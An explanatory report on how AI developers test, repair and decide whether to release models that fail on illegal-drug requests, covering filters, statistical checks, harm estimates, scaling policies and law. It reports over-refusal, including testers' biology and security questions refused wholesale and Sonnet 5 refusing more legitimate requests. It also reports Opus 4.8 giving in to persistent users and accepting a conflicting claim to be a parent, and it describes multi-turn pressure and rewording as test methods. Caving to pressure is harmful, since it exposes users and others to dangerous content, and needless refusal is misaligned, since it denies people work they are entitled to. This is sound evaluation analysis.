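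Fable 5's other filters affect some users much more than others. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions never triggered a switch to another model. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI had nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions refused. A filter on a specialist topic may make the product useless to specialists even though most users hardly notice it. A drug filter could have the same effect on nurses, pharmacists and people in recovery.

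When a drug filter triggers, it should send the request to a model with a strict drug prompt, or at least return emergency advice, because a blank refusal would be dangerous for someone whose friend has just overdosed. In Fable 5's consumer apps, a request that triggers the filter goes to an Opus model. The API blocks the request and returns a reason by default, but developers can turn on automatic switching.

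A classifier is easiest to justify if it checks answers only for instructions on making drugs, because few members of the public have a legitimate need for such instructions. Questions about drug use depend more on context, which a well-trained model can handle better than a filter can. A sensible plan is to correct the system prompt at once, add drug examples to the next training run, and block only the clearest cases. If the new model passes testing on the API without the system prompt, the developer can then check whether a milder prompt is enough.

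### Checking that a repair worked

A model's score on a drug-safety test can improve after a change that didn't fix the problem, because the model may have overfit to the test or started refusing all drug requests. To check, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same harmful and legitimate drug requests, with the same settings and grader, and compare the results request by request.

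Suppose the old version fails on 50 of 200 harmful requests. The new version passes 36 of those but fails on 6 that the old one passed, which leaves 20 failures. The failure rate has fallen from 25% to 10%. If *b* is the number of requests that improved, *c* the number that got worse and *n* the total, the approximate 95% margin on the change is

1.96 × √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*

The margin of error here is about ±6 points, so the 15-point fall is clearly real for requests like these. The six new failures are also worth examining closely, because the repair may have introduced a problem that caused them all.

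The set of legitimate drug questions needs to be just as large. If the new version refuses none of 200 such questions, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The test also needs a helpfulness score like the one Yuan and colleagues used, because a model that answers every question by naming a website would have no refusals but might leave a patient without an answer.

#### New requests and longer conversations

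The developer should test on some requests that were not used in training or prompt writing, preferably ones written by other people. If the failure rate falls from 25% to 10% on the familiar requests but only from 25% to 20% on the new ones, the model has mostly learned to handle the familiar requests. A system prompt can overfit in the same way if someone keeps editing it until the known failures disappear.

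Testing with single requests also misses failures that appear only under pressure. In a small number of influence operation tests, Opus 4.8 correctly refused at first and then gave in to a persistent user, often describing its earlier caution as excessive. Anthropic found that in one child safety conversation, the model accepted a user's new claim to be the child's parent, although it conflicted with what the user had said before. Tests on illegal drugs should include users who change their story or ask for the same information in smaller parts.

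Fable 5.1's system prompt has a rule for users who keep rewording a refused request, but it applies to song lyrics. After declining to reproduce a text, Claude should also decline narrower or reworded versions for the rest of the conversation. The drug paragraph that Willison reprints has no such rule. Adding one would be an easy experiment, as long as the model could still help if the conversation turned into an emergency.

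#### Reading the transcripts

Someone with knowledge of drug health should read a sample of the passes as well as the failures. Fable 5.1 tends to decline the explicit request and then supply related detail, and a grader that gives too much weight to the opening sentence could easily pass such a response.

The reader should also see any reasoning the product shows to users. Anthropic found a few cases where summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning revealed sensitive content that the final answer had correctly withheld. Safe-completion training wouldn't directly prevent this, because its reward depends only on the final answer.

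#### Losses in other categories

Changing how a model handles drug requests can also affect how it handles other sensitive subjects. In cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. In the July tests, Sonnet 5 completed 91.55% of permitted security requests, while Opus 5 completed 99.82%. Sonnet 5 refused only about 3 percentage points more of the malicious requests than Opus 5 did.

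The check should cover behavior as well as scores. Opus 4.8's drug answers improved and its single-turn score for self-harm barely changed, but it more often suggested contested substitutes for self-harm and made inaccurate promises about the confidentiality of crisis lines. No evidence shows that the drug improvement caused these problems, since a new model changes in many ways at once. To find out, the developer would have to train two versions that differ only in the changes meant to improve drug answers.

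Disordered eating and self-harm are the best categories to check first, because they involve similar judgments about harm reduction. Patients' questions about prescribed drugs should come next, since an overcautious repair is most likely to make the model refuse them. If results in a category get worse, the developer should test it again with new requests before changing the model, in case the decline is due to chance.

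## How to decide whether a remaining gap is acceptable

Even a successful repair leaves some failures, and someone has to decide whether to release the model anyway. The failure rate alone isn't enough to decide this. A 5% rate could mean a few careless remarks or a serious danger, depending on what the failed answers contain, who receives them and how much they add to what those people could already do.

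### Five things to estimate

The first step is to assess severity, which a tester can't do from a pass rate alone. Someone who knows the subject reads the failed answers and grades each one by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, including how many people it could hurt. For drugs, this means separating answers about production from answers about use.

The next factor is uplift, the amount an answer adds to what the person could do with other sources. The estimate depends on which other sources the developer counts. For weapons, Anthropic compares its models with the tools available in 2023, and OpenAI compares its own with those available in 2021. Fixed dates prevent either company from excusing its model's answers by pointing to the other's current model.

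Reach is the number of people who can use the model and are likely to ask. A business that builds on the API should estimate reach for its own users, since a tax program and a nightlife app may receive very different questions even if they run on the same model.

The developer then estimates how many harmful answers other safeguards would stop. A safeguard should count only if it covers both the category of harm and the route people use to access the model. A filter for biological weapons may not stop answers about drugs, and the claude.ai system prompt doesn't apply to API requests.

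The last thing to estimate is how many people with legitimate questions a stricter rule would turn away and what would happen to them.

The first four estimates combine into a rough figure for expected harm per year:

*H* = *N* × *f* × (1 − *g*) × *u* × *L*

Here *N* is the number of harmful requests per year, *f* is the failure rate, and *g* is the share of harmful answers that other safeguards stop. If an answer gets through, *u* is the chance that it causes serious harm that would not otherwise have happened, and *L* is the number of people harmed when it does.

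### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented. They compare a category with a 25% failure rate and one with a 1% failure rate.

| | Advice on drug use | Help with a mass-casualty weapon |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests per year (*N*) | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Failure rate (*f*) | 25% | 1% |
| Share stopped by other safeguards (*g*) | 0% | 50% |
| Harmful answers that get through | 50,000 | 10 |
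| Chance that an answer causes harm (*u*) | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| People seriously harmed each time (*L*) | 1 | 50,000 |
| Expected number seriously harmed per year | 10 | 50 |

Drug requests produce 5,000 times as many harmful answers as weapons requests, but the expected harm from weapons requests is five times as great. A developer with time to fix only one category should fix weapons, which has the 1% failure rate.

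The conclusion depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If one drug answer in 500 caused serious harm, the drug total would be 100 people a year, twice the weapons total. If the filters stopped 95% of the weapons answers, the weapons total would fall to five. A developer should try a range of values and see whether the decision changes.

The two totals also describe different kinds of harm, since the drug figure means about ten people hurt in most years and the weapons figure means a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that harms 50,000. Many people would want to spend more to prevent the attack than the averages suggest, because a society can notice scattered injuries and correct the cause, but may learn of a weapons failure only after the attack.

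Some drug answers also prevent harm, which answers about weapons almost never do. The developer should subtract the harm prevented from the harm caused. If the same 50,000 answers kept six people a year from an overdose, the net number of people harmed would be four a year.

Suppose a stricter system prompt would halve the failure rate for drugs, preventing five serious harms a year, but would also turn away 10,000 more people with legitimate questions. The change breaks even if one in 2,000 of those people comes to serious harm for lack of an answer. If the prompt still allows emergency advice and warnings about dangerous combinations, the true rate is probably lower, which would make the stricter prompt worthwhile. For weapons, halving the failure rate would prevent an expected 25 serious harms, and the people turned away would mostly be students and researchers who lose some time, so a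 strict prompt is much easier to justify.

For severe categories, the failure rate must also be lower than an ordinary test can confirm. Opus 4.8 passed all 300 requests in a test on elections, but that only supports a true failure rate below about 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 requests without a failure. This is one reason to put filters around a model for the worst harms, however well it scores.

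A developer that decides to accept a gap should write down why. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company documents its justification for accepting a severe risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. OpenAI doesn't apply this procedure to drugs, but it would work for them too. For example, a developer might accept a failure rate of up to 10% on questions about drug use, allow no failures in 300 requests about production, and cap refusals of legitimate drug questions at 1%. It would reopen the decision if it began offering the product to teenagers, or if the next model was much better at chemistry.

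### Why a more capable model needs a new decision

A refusal matters only if the model could have helped. FAR.AI, the research organization that measured the safety gap, made this argument in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* in early 2025. Its researchers scored four models on WMDP-Chem, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could contribute to chemical weapons. The questions are harmless enough that models usually answer them. The researchers then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

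| Model | Correct on the knowledge test | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on knowledge, so a test of knowledge alone would have rated them as equally dangerous. A test of compliance alone would have rated o1 the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 scored far higher on knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two scores, which gives at least 0.35 for GPT-4o and less than about 0.11 for o1.

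FAR.AI thought o1 looked safe to offer through a controlled API, as long as OpenAI kept the weights secure. Someone who obtained the weights could remove the refusals and would then have a knowledgeable model. FAR.AI concluded that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even with broader access, but that GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards.

These conclusions depend on cutoffs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. FAR.AI calls the cutoffs arbitrary and the exercise a proof of concept. Multiple-choice accuracy is also a weak measure of practical help. With four options per question, guessing would score 25%, so Gemini's 45% reflects less knowledge than it appears to. The researchers tested the released models because they had no access to versions without safety training.

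Developers of current models can now seldom argue that a failure is harmless because the model knows too little. Anthropic assumes that even Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model from October 2026, could substantially help a person with only modest technical training produce a known chemical or biological weapon.

#### Whether better chemistry makes the drug gap worse

Whether a remaining gap is acceptable depends on which drug requests the model fails on. For requests about production, the same failure rate becomes more serious as models get better at chemistry. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of these requests, and one in ten of those answers would work. Then 0.5% of the people who ask get usable help. If the next model also fails on 5%, but six in ten of its harmful answers would work, 3% get usable help, which is six times as many even though the published score is the same.

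In Anthropic's weapons tests, biology experts found Mythos Preview very good at combining published knowledge and weaker at problems that need a new approach. Two chemical weapons experts reached similar conclusions. Anthropic cites this weakness as a reason to think the model can't yet do much for people who want to develop novel weapons. The weakness is less reassuring about drugs, because making a known drug depends mainly on established knowledge.

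For questions about drug use, more knowledge could make an answer safer or more dangerous. A better-informed model is less likely to make a mistake about a drug interaction, which helps someone who would have taken the drug anyway. But it may also sound more trustworthy and persuade a hesitant person to take it. The Claude failures that Anthropic has described since May mostly concern use, so rising chemistry ability has probably increased the danger less than if the failures concerned production. To check this, Anthropic could ask specialists to grade the drug answers of helpful-only versions of successive models for accuracy and practical usefulness, scoring use and production separately.

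A model's capability can also change a decision before anyone measures a failure rate. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this evidence and a recent security incident as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. The concern was what the model could do if something went wrong, even if that happened rarely.

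### Written thresholds for weapons, none for drugs

Chemical and biological weapons fall under far more formal rules than drugs do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains the original idea as a set of if-then commitments, under which a model that exceeds a capability threshold gets stricter safeguards. Anthropic tests for these thresholds partly with helpful-only models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has two thresholds for these weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards.

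A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic then runs real-time classifiers, controls who can get exemptions from them, rewards people who report ways around them, and secures the model's weights.

The CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred or so specialists with the expertise the team would otherwise need. For CB-2, Anthropic plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

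Developers can also tighten protections before a model reaches the next threshold. Anthropic says none of its autumn 2026 models in the 5.5 series reached CB-2, but it gave Claude Opus 5.5 broader safeguards because that model was more capable than the others. These safeguards also limit some biology research. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 got the same safeguards as the older Opus 5.

OpenAI's framework has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model in the lowest tier adds little to public information or gives minor help to experts. A model in the middle tier gives novices meaningfully more help creating known biological or chemical threats than they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model in the highest tier could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or could create a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

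OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and it also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels.

For these weapons, the companies treat uncertainty as a reason to apply protections. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether its models have reached CB-1, but it applies the protections anyway. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

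Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework has a threshold for illegal drugs or sets a failure rate above which the company would delay a release. OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks, the weapons above, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Anthropic says its policy focuses on catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects.

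Drugs are still subject to rules. OpenAI's framework for severe risks used to cover persuasion. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company now handles it through its public rules for model behavior, limits on political uses and investigations of misuse. Drugs are handled in much the same way. The developer trains and tests the model on the subject, but no published rule connects a test result to a release decision.

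Treating drug harms differently from catastrophic ones is reasonable up to a point. Overdoses usually harm people one at a time, and a developer can correct a bad pattern of answers once it notices the harm. But a developer can still set a standard for harms below the catastrophic level. Setting it before testing would make a bad result harder to excuse.

Pass marks have practical drawbacks. The test changes often enough that a model could fail this month with answers that would have passed last month. A developer could also meet a strict mark by making the model refuse nearly every drug question. The developer can reduce the first problem by rerunning an older model alongside the new one, and the second by also setting a limit on over-refusal. With separate marks for drug production and drug use, many minor failures would not make a few serious ones harder to notice.

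### What Anthropic decided in April

A model with a poor drug score may be restricted for other reasons. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its cybersecurity abilities. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and attackers could have used the same abilities. Anthropic says its scaling policy did not require the restriction, and it does not mention the model's poor drug score as a reason.

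Anthropic says it added the drug category to drive and measure improvement, including in future models for general release. The timing was sensible because only cybersecurity partners were using the model. Although *f* in the formula was high, *N* was close to zero, so the drug failures could do little harm.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to the models that followed. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the public nine days later, even though drugs were its weakest category on single requests, and the problem was still substantial on the API in September. By then the models had far greater reach. Anthropic presumably judged the risk tolerable, perhaps because of the improvement on claude.ai or because most of the described failures concerned drug use, but it hasn't published that judgment or the reasoning behind it.

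### Objections to the way developers decide

The most common complaint is that developers assess their own models. They set the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether to release models they hope to sell. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations.

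Vague thresholds make this worse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, points out that OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The company can therefore choose the reading it prefers after it sees the results.

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold shows how much wording can matter. In April, the definition covered a model that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams that have expert support to develop novel weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, this already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, and said it would probably revise the text. The revision took effect on May 26, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) page. Two weeks later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the new definition, although it called the judgment "much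 less clear" than before. It also said the model could probably speed up expert teams and materially increase their chances of success, which might have met the April definition.

In Anthropic's defense, it had announced the likely change before releasing Mythos 5, and the new definition is more specific. It also put new biology classifiers on the public version of the model, even though the model did not count as having reached the threshold under the company's own rules. Self-assessment doesn't always favor the company, since Anthropic added a drug category that lowered its model's score and published the result. But a system that depends on such choices doesn't protect outsiders when a company chooses otherwise, and Anthropic gave no comparable drug figure for most of its later models.

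An overall average can hide a gap in one category. Mythos Preview's overall score of 97.84% would have met a release rule that required 97%, despite its drug result. A separate rule for each category could catch such a gap, but small samples give noisy results, so a good model could fail by chance. Repeating a failed test with new requests before delaying a release is a better way to handle that noise than relying on the average.

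The argument that information is "available elsewhere" is harder to assess because it is often correct. Even when each fact is public, the finished answer may not be, because a model can collect scattered facts, explain them to someone who couldn't follow the originals, and correct that person's mistakes.

The examples of minimal or minor help in OpenAI's lowest weapons tier include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. That may make sense for biological weapons, where a novice also needs skill and equipment, but it would be a poor standard for advice about drug use, which a person can follow immediately.

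If anyone can easily find the information, refusing to give it does as little harm as answering, because a patient who is refused can find it elsewhere. A developer that uses public availability to excuse harmful answers should therefore also count it when estimating the harm a stricter rule would do. The developer could have specialists research the drug requests for a fixed time without AI, then have other specialists judge how much each model answer adds to what the first group found.

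Companies can make a similar argument about competitors, claiming that their own model adds little risk because others are just as dangerous. Anthropic's policy allows this reasoning, but if it plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk assessment. The company also promises to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even when its own contribution to the total is small. The same honesty would help with drugs, because advice can be dangerous even if other chatbots also give it.

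### What the law requires

The European Union and California both require something of developers in this area, but their rules are about catastrophes and large-scale risks.

The European Commission describes the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign commit to setting criteria for acceptable systemic risk, checking whether the model meets them, and using the result to decide whether to proceed, according to the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that companies must compare their estimates of a risk's probability and severity with measurable tiers defined in advance. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the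 market, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

This procedure is close to what a developer would want for drugs, because it sets criteria before the results come in and ends with a recorded decision. But OpenAI wrote its framework partly to satisfy the Code, whose four risk areas do not include drugs. A company can apparently meet these commitments without setting any standard for answers about drugs.

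California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, they must also send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that the harm must come from a single incident.

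That last condition excludes most drug harm. If a chatbot's advice contributed to 100 separate overdoses in a year, none would reach the limit on its own. Anthropic and OpenAI use nearly the same figures in the definitions they wrote for legal compliance, so their formal risk assessments also exclude most drug harm.

California lawmakers also accepted a narrow version of the "available elsewhere" argument. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an exemption for information that a model gives in substantially the same form as a public source. A model that repeated a published leaflet would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a personal plan assembled from ten leaflets would, because no public source contains it in that form.

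Neither set of rules therefore specifies an acceptable failure rate for drug requests, so a company could comply with both and still release a model that fails on a quarter of them.

### What outside evaluators examine

Outside testing follows the same priorities. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked external groups, including government organizations, to test cyber abilities, loss of control, harmful manipulation and the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some evaluators have access to models without harmlessness training, which would be very useful for measuring how safety training changed responses about drugs, but Anthropic mentions only systemic risks in its description of the program.

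Anthropic's policy also requires an outside review of a risk report when the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and when the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. None of these reviews has to consider the drug category.

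Outside testing and review can answer part of the complaint that developers grade themselves, but they may not help with drugs. AI safety researchers at METR, for example, tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic to see whether it could automate AI research, and specialists in that subject aren't necessarily good judges of advice about opioids. A useful outside review of the drug gap would need people with experience in drug-related health and in misuse. They would need to see the failed answers sorted by subtopic and severity, how often the model refuses legitimate drug questions, and the developer's written reasons for releasing it. The developer could share this material confidentially with a small group and let them publish their conclusion without the harmful answers.
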